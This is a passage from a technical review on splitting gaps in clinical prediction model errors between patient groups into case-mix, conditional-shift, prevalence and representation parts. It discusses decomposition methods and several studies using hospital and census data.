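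The cardiac arrest result is the reverse case, because the difference is large but barely detectable in the data. Suppose the death rates in Xu and colleagues' counts are the true risks. A pooled model that uses only the diagnosis would give all cardiac arrest patients a risk of 21 percent, although the risk for Asian patients is 41 percent. This underestimate adds 0.037 to the Brier score of the 27 Asian patients with cardiac arrest, but only 0.002 to the score of all 522 Asian patients. For comparison, a model that gives each Asian patient the group's average risk has a Brier score of 0.085.

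Sensitivity could change far more. At a threshold of 30 percent, the pooled model would flag none of the 27 patients and a group-aware model would flag all of them. These patients account for 11 of the 49 deaths among Asian patients, so the group's sensitivity would rise by 22 percentage points. At a threshold of 10 or 50 percent, the two models would agree on all 27 patients, so sensitivity would not change.

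## Splitting an error gap into parts

A test can show that risks differ between groups, but a hospital also needs to know how much of its error gap comes from that difference. A decomposition splits the gap into parts that add up to the total, usually one for case mix and one for conditional shift. Suppose a hospital uses one fixed model for two groups, and the only recorded feature is the severity of the illness:

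| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with low severity | 80% | 50% |
| Patients with high severity | 20% | 50% |
| Error rate at low severity | 10% | 12% |
| Error rate at high severity | 30% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | 14% | 26% |

The gap is 12 percentage points. Group B has more high-severity patients, whose outcomes are harder to predict, and it also has a higher error rate at each level of severity. If group A had group B's mix of patients but kept its own error rate at each level, its overall error would rise from 14 to 20 percent, so case mix accounts for 6 points. The remaining 6 points come from the difference in error rates at the same severity, and a decomposition assigns them to conditional shift.

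Changing the error rates before the case mix gives a different split. If group A kept its own mix of patients but had group B's error rates, its overall error would be 17.6 percent. Conditional shift then accounts for 3.6 percentage points of the gap and case mix for 8.4.

### Why the order matters

Let $p_a(x)$ be the share of group $a$ with features $x$, and $m_a(x)$ the model's average error for those patients. The gap is then

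$$\underbrace{\sum_x (p_B-p_A)\,m_A}_{6.0} + \underbrace{\sum_x p_A\,(m_B-m_A)}_{3.6} + \underbrace{\sum_x (p_B-p_A)(m_B-m_A)}_{2.4}.$$

The last term exists only because the groups differ in both ways. Group B's share of high-severity patients is 30 percentage points higher, and its extra error is 8 points larger at high severity than at low severity, so the term is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points. Taking case mix first adds these 2.4 points to conditional shift, while the reverse order adds them to case mix.

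If earlier diagnosis gave group B the same severity mix as group A, and error rates at each severity stayed the same, group B's error would fall by 8.4 points. If a better model gave group B the error rates of group A, with no change in its patients, the error would fall by 6 points. These add up to more than the gap because each change reduces the effect of the other. A hospital choosing between the two should compare the 8.4 points from one order with the 6 points from the other.

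In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa split the difference between two populations' rates into a part for their composition and a part for the rates within each category. In 1973, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately did something similar for wage gaps by fitting a regression line in each group. In this example, the error rate is 10 + 20 × severity in group A and 12 + 28 × severity in group B, where severity is 0 or 1. The 30-point difference in severity accounts for 0.3 × 20 = 6 points with group A's line and 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 points with group B's. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) explains that the two methods give the same result only in special circumstances. They do so here because both error and severity are yes-or-no variables.

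Economists call the order problem the choice of reference group, and IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* lists it among the method's drawbacks. According to *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026), this choice can reverse the conclusion. For example, suppose group B's error rates were 30 percent at low severity and 20 percent at high severity, for an overall error rate of 25 percent. Case mix would widen the gap by 6 points if calculated with group A's error rates, but narrow it by 3 points if calculated with group B's.

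A common way to get a single answer is to average the results from the two orders, which gives 7.2 points for case mix and 4.8 for conditional shift in the original example. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* also avoids a separate interaction term, because results without one are easier to interpret. Averaging is a convention, however, and neither average is the effect of a remedy.

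The same manual warns against confusing decomposition with regression. Race may strongly predict poverty in a regression even if changes in racial composition explain little of the change in poverty between two years. Likewise, severity can be the best predictor of a model's errors yet explain none of the gap if both groups are equally ill.

### Reweighting patients to match a group

With dozens of features, it is impossible to list an error rate for every combination. Pfohl and colleagues instead reweight the whole population so that it resembles one group. To match group $a$ on the features, they give each patient a weight proportional to $P(A=a\mid X=x)$, the probability that someone with those features belongs to the group. They then compare the group's own error with the weighted error of the population, $M_a$:

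$$T_a = E[m\mid A=a] - M_a,$$

where $m$ is the error for one patient. If $T_a$ is zero, the features account for the difference between the group and the population.

If the groups in the severity example are the same size, the population's error is 20 percent, and group B's is 6 points higher. Reweighting the population to group B's severity mix raises its error to 24 percent, which reduces the gap to 2 points. The reweighting uses probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, so it avoids the extreme weights that make some other comparisons unstable.

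The population includes the group itself, which can make the remaining difference small. If group B made up 90 percent of patients, the difference would be 0.4 points instead of 2, even if each group's error rate at each severity stayed the same. A small $T_a$ for a large group is therefore weak evidence that its errors match those of other patients with the same features.

The same procedure can match patients on the outcome or on the model's score, and the choice can change the result. In the earlier label-shift example, two equally large groups with prevalences of 10 and 20 percent take the same test. The best pooled model has Brier scores of 0.078 in the first group and 0.120 in the second. Matching on the outcome accounts for the whole gap, but a decomposition by features, in either order, assigns about 70 percent of it to conditional shift, so a large conditional part is not evidence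 of a cause beyond prevalence.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) applies the outcome-based approach to the eICU intensive care data. It splits the gap between patient subgroups in a version of log loss into a part due to prevalence and a part due to how well the model performs at the same prevalence. The effect of prevalence was "quite dramatic" in the public sample of the data. A decomposition by features could have counted much of that effect as conditional shift.

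Pfohl and colleagues applied their method to California census records, dividing people into six racial and ethnic groups. One task, using records of about 950,000 people, was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year. The other, using records of about 730,000 people, was to predict whether someone aged 65 or younger who earned less than $30,000 had public health insurance.

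The features accounted for more of the error differences in the income task than in the insurance task. Adding group membership to the model improved predictions for nearly all groups in the insurance task but helped less in the income task. Both results suggest more conditional shift in the insurance task. Yet prevalence varied more in the income task, so a larger difference in prevalence did not go with a larger unexplained gap. Prevalence ranged from 20 percent among Hispanic people to 50 percent among White people in the income task, and from 29 percent among Asian people to 51 percent among Black people in the insurance task.

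These results are about people's finances, so they do not show how common conditional shift is in medicine. The features included place of birth in one task and ancestry in the other, which may partly reveal a person's group. If they do, matching on them can account for a gap even if conditional shift caused it.

The smallest group in the income task, with 8,910 members, combined American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. A pooled model was miscalibrated for this group. Training a separate model for the group fixed the problem, but adding group membership to the pooled model did not. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have fitted the group poorly because it had so few members. So even when features relate to outcomes differently in one group, a model that includes group membership may not learn the difference.

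### Comparing groups only where they overlap

Reweighting cannot show how a model would perform for patients who do not exist in one of the groups. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore measure the conditional part only where two populations overlap. They define a shared population in which the share of people with features $x$ is

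$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_A(x)\,p_B(x)}{p_A(x)+p_B(x)}.$$

This share is large for features that are common in both populations and zero for features that are absent from either. To estimate it, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which population each person comes from, then give more weight to people whose population the classifier predicts with less confidence.

The decomposition moves from population A's features to the shared ones, then switches from A's errors to B's, and then moves to B's features. In the severity example, 68 percent of the shared population has low severity. The error rises from 14 to 16.3 percent in the first step, to 20.9 percent in the second, and to 26 percent in the third. The second step, 4.5 points, is the conditional part, and the other two make up the case-mix part.

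Cai and colleagues tested this with a model trained on 2018 census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person was employed. They deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. The model's accuracy was 70 percent in West Virginia and 61 percent in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed much of the drop to conditional shift. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent, without any training data from Maryland.

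Two further experiments varied the ages in the training data. When the data included only people up to 25, most of the loss came from the last step, which covers features that are rare or absent in the training data. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66 to 73 percent. When young people were merely overrepresented, more of the loss came from the first step, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent. The decomposition pointed to a suitable remedy each time, but Cai and colleagues had created the problems and knew what was missing, whereas a hospital that finds a large conditional part still has to guess which variable to add.

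Their last experiment shows a risk of methods that make two populations look alike to a model. On satellite images, one such method reduced the loss due to differences in features but increased the conditional part, and the resulting model was no more accurate in the new setting than one trained in the ordinary way.

Restricting the comparison to the overlap can misclassify part of the error gap. The last step uses population B's errors, so if the relationship between features and outcome differs among people who have no counterpart in population A, the decomposition counts that difference as case mix.

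### Tracing a gap to particular variables

A hospital that knows whether case mix or conditional shift is responsible still has many possible repairs. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, break the parts down further by variable. They trained a model to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using data from general patients at a safety-net hospital, which serves many people with little or no insurance. When they applied the model to patients with heart failure, its accuracy dropped from 70 to 53 percent.

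The method first changes the distribution of four demographic variables, then the distribution of 16 diagnoses given those variables, and finally the risk for patients with the same features. Most of the drop came from case mix. Simply comparing averages would have done little to explain why, because nearly every variable differed significantly between the populations. The decomposition pointed to two diagnoses: drug-related or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since more than 80 percent of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

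To rank the diagnoses in the conditional part, Feng and colleagues test how well different sets of them account for the changes in error. For each set, they restrict how risk can change. The new risk can depend on the original risk, the demographic variables and the diagnoses in the set, but on the other diagnoses only through the original risk. A set gets a high value if this restricted change in risk still reproduces most of the variation between kinds of patient in how much the error changes. A diagnosis's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the sets to which it could be added. These values do not depend on the order of the diagnoses, but the three larger parts still have a fixed order, with case mix before conditional shift.

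The variable whose slope changes most does not always affect errors the most. In one simulation, one variable's coefficient fell from 2 to 0.8 and another's from 0.4 to −0.4. The second change was smaller but reversed the direction of the relationship, and it explained more of the change in accuracy. A hospital that ranked the variables by their interaction terms would therefore have put the less important one first.

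An average can also hide a large rise in error in a small group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT for finding such groups. The analyst chooses the smallest group size and the smallest increase in error that would matter. SHIFT uses one part of the data to search for a group whose error rises by more than this amount, with separate searches for case mix and conditional shift. It then tests the group on the remaining data, which prevents the search itself from producing a false finding. In simulated data where one group had a conditional shift, SHIFT detected it in 56 percent of runs, compared with 26 and 6 percent for two standard tests.

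If SHIFT finds a group, it tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the increase. It flags any set of variables that the data do not rule out. A flag is therefore weak evidence in a small dataset, where the test may lack the power to rule out much. Singh and colleagues recommend that an expert check the flagged variables before anyone changes the model.

They compared a targeted repair with a general one for a model that predicts public health insurance. The model came from 3,166 people in Nebraska, and they applied it to 12,000 people in Louisiana. SHIFT found a group, about half of the Louisiana data, in which conditional shift reduced accuracy by 19.4 percent, and flagged demographic variables as a possible explanation. The general repair retrained the model for everyone with all variables. The targeted repair changed it only for the affected group and only with respect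 to the flagged variables. The AUROCs were:

| | All of Louisiana | Group where the original model did badly | Group where the general repair did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.692 | 0.590 | Not reported |
| General repair | 0.730 | 0.673 | 0.418 |
| Targeted repair | 0.748 | 0.677 | 0.664 |

The targeted repair did better in every column, but the evidence for its advantage is not strong. The 95 percent intervals for all of Louisiana overlap (0.710 to 0.750 for the general repair and 0.728 to 0.768 for the targeted one). The difference in the last column is much larger, but its intervals also overlap. That comparison also favours the targeted repair because the general repair did badly in that group, so almost any other reasonable model would look better there. There is more convincing evidence that retraining for everyone can harm some people while improving the average.

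Feng and colleagues had also studied a move from Nebraska to Louisiana, and found that income contributed most to the conditional part. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier analysis treated age, sex and race as background variables and did not rank them. Still, a developer could have chosen a different fix depending on which analysis they read.

SHIFT's hospital example shows that an apparent shift can come from differences in how data are extracted. Singh and colleagues moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, where its accuracy was 6.1 percent lower. SHIFT ranked the number of emergency department visits highest for both case mix and conditional shift. The hospitals' data systems extracted this number differently, so retraining the model would have adapted it to a data error. After the extraction difference was corrected, case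 mix no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group that SHIFT could find.

### From hospitals to patient groups

Most of these experiments did not compare patient groups defined by race or sex. Cai and colleagues compared states, age ranges and sets of satellite images. Feng and colleagues compared heart failure patients with general patients, and one state with another. Singh and colleagues compared two states and two hospitals. Only the census study and the eICU analysis split gaps between groups within one population, and of the two, only the eICU analysis used clinical data.

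The same mathematics applies to patient groups, with a group label replacing the site label. Pfohl and colleagues applied Cai and colleagues' weights to groups in their simulations and got largely consistent results. But the interpretation changes. In a comparison between hospitals, the one that supplied the training data is a natural starting point, which gives some reason to prefer one order. A comparison between women and men within a hospital has no such starting point.

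A pooled model's errors also depend on each group's share of the training data. In the earlier example, with risks of 10 percent in the majority and 30 percent in the minority, the difference in Brier scores is 0.152 if the minority makes up 10 percent of the training data and 0.120 if the shares are equal. The conditional part of the gap shrinks by about a fifth even though the patients' risks don't change. This part therefore includes some of the effect of representation, which a two-way split doesn't measure separately.

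### What the parts leave out

The conditional part measures a difference in errors, not in risk. Suppose patients with the same features have a 30 percent risk in one group and a 70 percent risk in the other. A model trained on equal numbers from both groups, without group membership as an input, predicts 50 percent for everyone. The Brier score is then 0.25 in both groups, so there is no gap to split, even though conditional shift is large. A model that also used group membership would lower both scores to 0.21, but a hospital that looked only at the parts of a gap would miss this improvement.

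A poorly fitted model can also create a conditional part when patients with the same features have the same risk in both groups. Suppose that risk is 20 percent, but a group-aware model trained on too few minority patients predicts 20 percent for the majority and 50 percent for the minority. Its Brier score is 0.16 for the majority and 0.25 for the minority. Matching on the features leaves the whole difference, which looks like conditional shift. With a pooled model, matching can instead make a poor fit look like case mix. Pfohl and colleagues regard separating estimation error from the error of the best possible model as future work. Until that is done, a hospital should check how well its model fits each group before interpreting a decomposition.

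Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* that common ways of splitting a function into parts can assign a difference to the wrong cause. A flexible method is therefore not necessarily safer than the old regressions. The choice of error measure also matters, because Feng and colleagues' method works with errors that are averages over individual patients, such as misclassification. They leave AUROC, which compares pairs of patients, for future work.

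Group differences in unmeasured variables usually end up in the conditional part. Suppose the high-severity patients in the first example include severe cases, with an error rate of 20 percent, and very severe cases, with an error rate of 60 percent. If a quarter of group A's high-severity patients and half of group B's are very severe, that difference explains the groups' high-severity error rates of 30 and 40 percent. Recording the distinction would reduce the conditional part from 6 points to 1, when case mix comes first in the split. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender differences in the UK, describes this part as a mixture of different associations and unobserved factors. For prediction models, Feng and colleagues add differences in measurement error and in how the outcome is defined.

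For these reasons, the size of a part is not the causal effect of removing a difference. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) sets out conditions under which a part can be interpreted as the effect of an intervention that changes the distribution of the explanatory variables. For example, the estimate that earlier diagnosis would shrink the gap by 8.4 points depends on the assumption that patients diagnosed early would have the same error rate as those who already have low severity. If their early symptoms are harder to interpret, the model may make more errors for them, and the gap would shrink by less.

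## What studies of patient records have found

Many studies of patient records report gaps in error between groups, but few compare the risks of patients from different groups who have the same features. Most equalise one possible cause, usually the groups' shares of the training data, and then discuss what might explain the remaining gap. A Dutch study fitted a separate model to each group, which shows directly how each diagnosis relates to hospital admission in that group.

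### Hospital admissions in the Netherlands

*Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* (Parsons, Girwar and colleagues, 2026) used general practice records from 2016 to predict which patients would be admitted to hospital in 2017. Of the 112,872 patients, 83.8 percent had a Dutch background and 16.2 percent had a non-Western one, meaning they or a parent came from a non-Western country. The main model was a logistic regression on age, sex, household income and wealth, and 32 broad groups of diagnoses. It did not use migration background, so it was a pooled model.

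Prevalence can explain very little here, because 9.8 percent of the Dutch patients and 9.1 percent of the non-Western patients went into hospital. To test representation, Parsons and colleagues also trained the model on equal numbers, with 13,592 patients from each group. They tried two other models as well, one based on prescriptions and one that combines many decision trees. The false negative rates in the test data were:

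| Model | Dutch | Non-Western | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, all training patients | 0.333 | 0.349 | 0.016 |
| Diagnoses, equal numbers | 0.326 | 0.344 | 0.018 |
| Prescriptions | 0.384 | 0.402 | 0.018 |
| Diagnoses, decision trees | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.029 |

All four models missed a larger share of admissions among non-Western patients, but the gaps are small. The test data included 4,652 non-Western patients, and about 420 of them would have been admitted to hospital at the group's overall admission rate. A gap of 1.6 percentage points therefore amounts to about seven patients, and its 95 percent interval runs from roughly −3 to 7 points. The agreement between the models adds little evidence of a real difference, because they all made predictions for the same patients.

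The evidence for a gap in false positive rates is stronger. The main model's published accuracies imply rates of about 32 percent for Dutch patients and 29 percent for non-Western patients, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. This gap also explains the study's equalized odds ratio of 0.899 (1 would mean equal error rates), because the ratio of the false positive rates is 0.90, while the ratio of the sensitivities is 0.98.

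A group whose scores are lower overall will have a lower sensitivity and a lower false positive rate. The non-Western patients were on average four years younger than the Dutch patients and had fewer of the recorded conditions. These differences in case mix could therefore produce both gaps, even if the model predicted everyone's risk correctly.

Parsons and colleagues instead argue that the pooled model learned an average relationship between diagnoses and admission, and so underestimated non-Western patients' risk of admission. Conditional shift causes this kind of error. Calibration curves for each group would test the explanation directly by comparing predicted and actual admission rates, but Parsons and colleagues leave them for future work.

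Training the model on equal numbers of patients from each group left the gap in missed admissions about the same, which is some evidence that misfit was not the main cause. When the groups have the same case mix, a pooled model's predictions for one group are off by 84 percent of the difference in risk between the groups if that group makes up 16 percent of the data, and by 50 percent if it makes up half. Balancing the data should therefore have narrowed a gap caused mainly by misfit.

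### Why Shapley values cannot settle the question

The best evidence for conditional shift in the Dutch data is that, in the separate models, a diagnosis of malignancy had a substantially higher coefficient for non-Western patients than for Dutch patients. The coefficient for unstable chronic illness was almost the same in both groups (0.515 and 0.520). Parsons and colleagues did not use an interaction test to check whether chance could explain the difference for malignancy. Only 2.6 percent of the non-Western patients, or about 470 people, had the diagnosis.

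If cancer is more strongly linked to admission in non-Western patients than in Dutch patients, a pooled model should underestimate the risk of non-Western patients with cancer and miss more of their admissions. Parsons and colleagues looked for this using Shapley values, which divide a prediction or an error among the features. They found the opposite of what they expected, as cancer contributed less to the false negatives of non-Western patients than to those of Dutch patients.

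This result does not refute conditional shift, because a Shapley value averaged over a group depends on how common the feature is. In a simple additive model, take a yes-or-no feature with coefficient $\beta$ that a share $p$ of patients have. Its contribution is $\beta(1-p)$ for a patient who has it and $-\beta p$ for one who does not, so the average size of its contribution is

$$p\,\beta(1-p) + (1-p)\,\beta p = 2\beta p(1-p).$$

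Malignancy was about twice as common among Dutch patients as among non-Western patients (5.6 versus 2.6 percent). If its coefficient $\beta$ were the same in both groups, its average contribution would be 0.106$\beta$ for Dutch patients and 0.051$\beta$ for non-Western patients. The coefficient would have to be 2.1 times as large in the non-Western group for the contributions to be equal. Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that the lower frequency in the non-Western group matters, but doubt that it explains the whole pattern.

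They also calculated Shapley values for the predictions, which are no more informative about conditional shift. The values for malignancy were 57.3 in the Dutch group and 37.6 in the non-Western group. Both came from the same pooled model, which applies one coefficient to everyone, so the difference can only reflect which conditions the patients had.

The threshold is another reason a higher risk does not necessarily cause more false negatives. The main model flagged about a third of all patients, and malignancy was one of its strongest predictors, so it probably flagged most patients with cancer in both groups. A flagged patient is not a false negative, even if the model greatly underestimates their risk.

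Comparing predicted and actual admission rates among patients with cancer in each group would be a more direct check. If the rate for non-Western patients were higher than predicted, the comparison would still not show why. Parsons and colleagues suggest that these patients take part in cancer screening less often and are therefore diagnosed later, so the same entry in the record stands for more advanced disease. If so, recording the stage of the cancer might turn the conditional shift into a case-mix difference.

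A separate analysis found no significant direct effect of migration background on admission after accounting for age, sex, income and wealth (p = 0.68). It left out diagnoses because background may affect admission partly through them. It therefore does not show that patients with different backgrounds but the same diagnoses have the same risk.

### Prevalence can hide a gap as well as cause one

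The clearest case for prevalence as an explanation comes from the eICU intensive care records. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* examined APACHE IV, a score that predicts death in hospital, in the public sample of these records. Its accuracy and AUROC were both higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. The paper then weighted deaths and survivals so that both groups had the same death rate, adjusted the predictions to that rate, and averaged the results over death rates between the groups' actual rates.

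At equal death rates, the score was less accurate for African American patients. In the analysis, prevalence therefore accounts for slightly more than the whole accuracy gap, since the other part has the opposite sign. Prevalence made the score look better for African American patients than it was. A model that predicts survival for everyone shows how this can happen, because it is 88 percent accurate in a group where 12 percent die and 92 percent accurate in a group where 8 percent die. The result is therefore not evidence that prevalence explains why a model fails a disadvantaged group.

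The public sample is too small to support either part of this result. About 10 percent of the patients were African American and about 10 percent of patients died, so the comparison relied on few deaths, and the gap was well within the 95 percent confidence interval. In the full data, the two parts had the same signs but were much smaller than in the sample. The score worked about equally well in both groups, and the remaining difference in its clinical usefulness was largely due to prevalence.

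The part of the gap that remains at equal death rates would be zero if the groups differed only in prevalence. But presentation shift, case mix or poor calibration could all make it differ from zero, so it doesn't measure conditional shift. A second split in the same analysis comes closer to measuring misfit. It separately measures how well a score distinguishes patients who die from those who survive and how well its values match actual death rates. In the public sample, APACHE IV was badly miscalibrated for African American patients. In the full data its calibration was quite good, though still worse for them than for Caucasian patients. An average over all patients could still hide large differences for a few diagnoses, such as those Xu and colleagues estimated for other minority groups in eICU.

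Large error gaps can also occur when calibration is good in every group. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, studied a score called SPARRA in 4.3 million people in Scotland. General practitioners use it to find patients who may need an emergency admission in the coming year. The score was well calibrated across groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and place of residence, but its error rates varied widely between them.

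Thoma and colleagues define these rates differently from the other studies. Their false negative rate is the share of people below the threshold who went on to have an emergency admission or die. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent, and everyone below it has a risk of 8 percent in one group and 2 percent in another. A perfectly calibrated score would then have false negative rates of 8 and 2 percent, and no correction of the risk estimates could close this gap.

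Age and sex accounted for much of the variation in Scotland, as did the causes of admission. Admissions for heart and lung problems were easier to predict from the records than those for other causes, though how much easier varied between groups. A group whose emergencies tend to have less predictable causes will have more unexpected admissions, which is a difference in irreducible error. Because the score was well calibrated, a large average misfit is unlikely in the groups studied. Conditional shift is still possible, because a score can be right on average for a group while being too high for some members and too low for others.

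### How much a group's share matters

The strongest evidence that a group's representation in the training data affects model errors comes from experiments that varied it. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (Meissen, Breuer and colleagues, 2024) varied a group's share of the training images from 0 to 100 percent, keeping the total number fixed, in three large collections of chest X-rays. The models were trained only on healthy images and gave high anomaly scores to images that looked different. Half of the test images in every group showed disease, so differences in prevalence between the groups' test images could not cause a performance gap.

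Meissen and colleagues found that the models' performance in a group rose almost linearly with the group's share of the training data. The correlation was 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race, but only 0.40 for White patients alone. They measured performance with a variant of AUROC that takes sensitivity from all patients and the false positive rate from one group. A low value means that the model often classifies healthy members of that group as sick.

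A correlation shows how closely results follow a line but not how steep the line is. Raising a group's share of the training images from none to all changed performance by about 0.09 for women, 0.07 for young patients, 0.05 for men and 0.04 for old patients. Some of the gaps that remained at equal shares were larger than these changes. In one collection, performance was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women when training used equal numbers of men and women, and the fairest mix contained no men. In another, young patients scored 0.73 and old patients 0.63. There was no significant gap by race at equal shares.

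Representation affected performance, but equal representation did not make performance equal between the sexes or across age groups. Meissen and colleagues suggest that healthy images from some groups are harder for the models to learn, and mention errors in the disease labels as another possibility. They tested neither explanation.

The effect of representation in this experiment also depends on the groups' healthy members having different features, whether from presentation shift or case mix. If healthy X-rays of women and men looked the same, a model trained only on men would work equally well for women. The experiment did not measure conditional shift and is poorly suited to doing so, because its models never learn how features relate to disease.

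### Gaps that remain after balancing

Two studies of hospital records balanced the groups and still found differences, but neither isolates the effect of representation. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, predicted deaths in intensive care using MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. They divided 17,883 training stays into 30 groups by ethnicity, sex and insurance. They then sampled the same number of stays from each group, regardless of how many patients had died, and retrained the final layers of a neural network on this sample.

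False positive rates fell in every insurance group. The median rate fell from 31 to 23 percent for patients with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, and from 23 to 18 percent for patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The gap between them narrowed from 8 to 5 percentage points. Sensitivity still differed between groups. The model identified 94 percent of the deaths among Black women with Medicare but only 40 percent (two of five) among Black women in the "other" insurance category. With so few deaths, the second figure is nearly worthless as evidence.

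The evidence is stronger for a gap between White patients and those whose ethnicity the database lists as "Other". The model identified 75 percent of 304 deaths among the White patients. In the five largest sources of deaths within the "Other" category, it identified 109 of 112 (97 percent). The false positive rate was also higher for the "Other" patients, at 28 percent compared with 21 percent for White patients.

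Differences in prevalence could explain at least part of this, because the balancing did not change them. About 17 percent of the "Other" patients died, compared with 10 percent of the White patients. The network took demographic information as an input, so the higher death rate alone could have raised the "Other" group's scores, as in the earlier label-shift example. Higher scores would have raised both the group's sensitivity and its false positive rate.

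The study does not fully rule out unequal representation either. The network's earlier layers had learned from the unbalanced data and stayed fixed. The balanced sample must also have been small, because the smallest group had only 9 patients in a test set about a quarter of the size of the training set. If the proportions were similar, the training data had fewer than 40 stays for that group, which left about 1,100 stays in the whole balanced sample to train new layers with almost 200,000 parameters. Balancing may therefore have left every group short of data, instead of only some. Al Noman and colleagues did not measure conditional shift.

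The other study tried to predict depression in the year after childbirth. Ma, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression*, trained one model on records from a hospital in North Carolina and another on a national survey of new mothers. They then repeated the training with equal numbers of Hispanic, Black and White women, 1,200 of each from the hospital and 6,000 of each from the survey. The AUROCs were:

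| Data | Hispanic | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, all women | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.722 |
| Hospital, equal numbers | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| Survey, all women | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| Survey, equal numbers | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.714 |

In the hospital data, the gap between Hispanic and White women was not statistically significant before balancing (p = 0.170) or after it (p = 0.275), so there may be no gap to explain. In the survey, Hispanic and Black women both had a significantly lower AUROC than White women before and after balancing (all p < 0.01).

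Those p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from comparing average results over repeated random splits of the same data, and the splits share many of the same women. After balancing, the gap between Hispanic and White women in the survey was 0.017, smaller than the standard deviation across splits in either group.

Balancing cut that gap by about half, from 0.036 to 0.017. AUROC fell slightly for Hispanic women and much more for White women, because the model had lost most of its White training data. This suggests that White women had benefited from having more data. The result is weaker evidence of what would happen if the survey recruited more Hispanic women.

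Ma and colleagues suspect that some cases of depression in Hispanic women are missing from the records. At the hospital, 57 percent of Hispanic women had a screening result, compared with 68 percent of all women. The model's performance did not differ between women with public and private insurance, which they take as a sign that poverty does not explain the unequal errors. Missing diagnoses are a plausible explanation, but Ma and colleagues had no better measure of depression to check the records against. Missing diagnoses can produce conditional shift in the records even when the true risks are equal.

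Differences in case mix can cause unequal errors even when two groups have equal prevalence and representation, so any remaining gap is not necessarily due to conditional shift. In a made-up example, everyone in one group has a 10 percent risk, while half of another group has a 5 percent risk and the other half 15 percent. Prevalence is 10 percent in both groups. A model with unlimited data predicts every risk correctly, and doctors act at a threshold of 12 percent. The model flags nobody in the first group, so its sensitivity there is zero. In the second group it flags the high-risk half, who account for 75 percent of the cases, so its sensitivity is 75 percent, and the gap between the groups is due entirely to case mix.

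### Differences at a shared threshold

Medical imaging studies can help narrow down the cause by separating gaps in how well a model ranks patients from gaps in its error rates at a threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 117 chest X-ray models. Each model combined one of nine existing image networks with a simple classifier for one of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. They used the same threshold for all patients, set to give a sensitivity of 80 percent in separate data.

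The data included patients' race at two hospitals, one in Boston and one at Stanford. Within each hospital, none of the 117 models had a significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. The false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In the median model, the groups with the highest and lowest rates were 12 percentage points apart in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

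When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the patients from all hospitals, 40 models had a significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. The hospitals had different proportions of each group, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. The same problem could affect any study that combines sites.

Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the median false positive rate was 13 percent for Hispanic patients and 28 percent for White patients, and the median sensitivity was 50 percent and 70 percent, respectively. The models gave Hispanic patients lower scores whether or not they had the finding, so the lower false positive rate alone does not show that the models worked better for them.

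The results for sex were similar. The false positive rate differed significantly between women and men in 93 of the models in Boston and 55 at Stanford, but no model at either hospital had a significant difference in AUROC. Between age groups, however, AUROC differed significantly within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models. The results for insurance are the best evidence for case mix as an explanation. Patients with Medicare are much older than others, and when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age, the number of models with a significant difference in false positive rates fell from 116 to 18. Some of that fall may be due to the smaller groups. The race differences were more persistent, remaining significant in 88 models after matching on hospital, age band and the angle of the X-ray.

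To test whether unequal representation caused the differences, Lotfinia and colleagues trained their own image networks, some of them on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category. The median difference in false positive rates between racial categories was 9.6 percentage points with balanced data and 8.9 with the natural mix. It was 9.3 with a network that had random weights and so had learned nothing from any patient. This is good evidence that the data used to train the image networks did not cause the differences. But the classifiers built on these networks were always trained on unbalanced data, so the groups' shares of that data could still have contributed.

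The lack of significant AUROC differences is also only weak evidence that the groups' AUROCs were similar, because the study could have missed a gap large enough to matter. In Boston, the median difference between the best and worst racial groups was 0.060, and chance alone would have produced about 0.046. A difference had to reach about 0.082 to count as significant in a single test.

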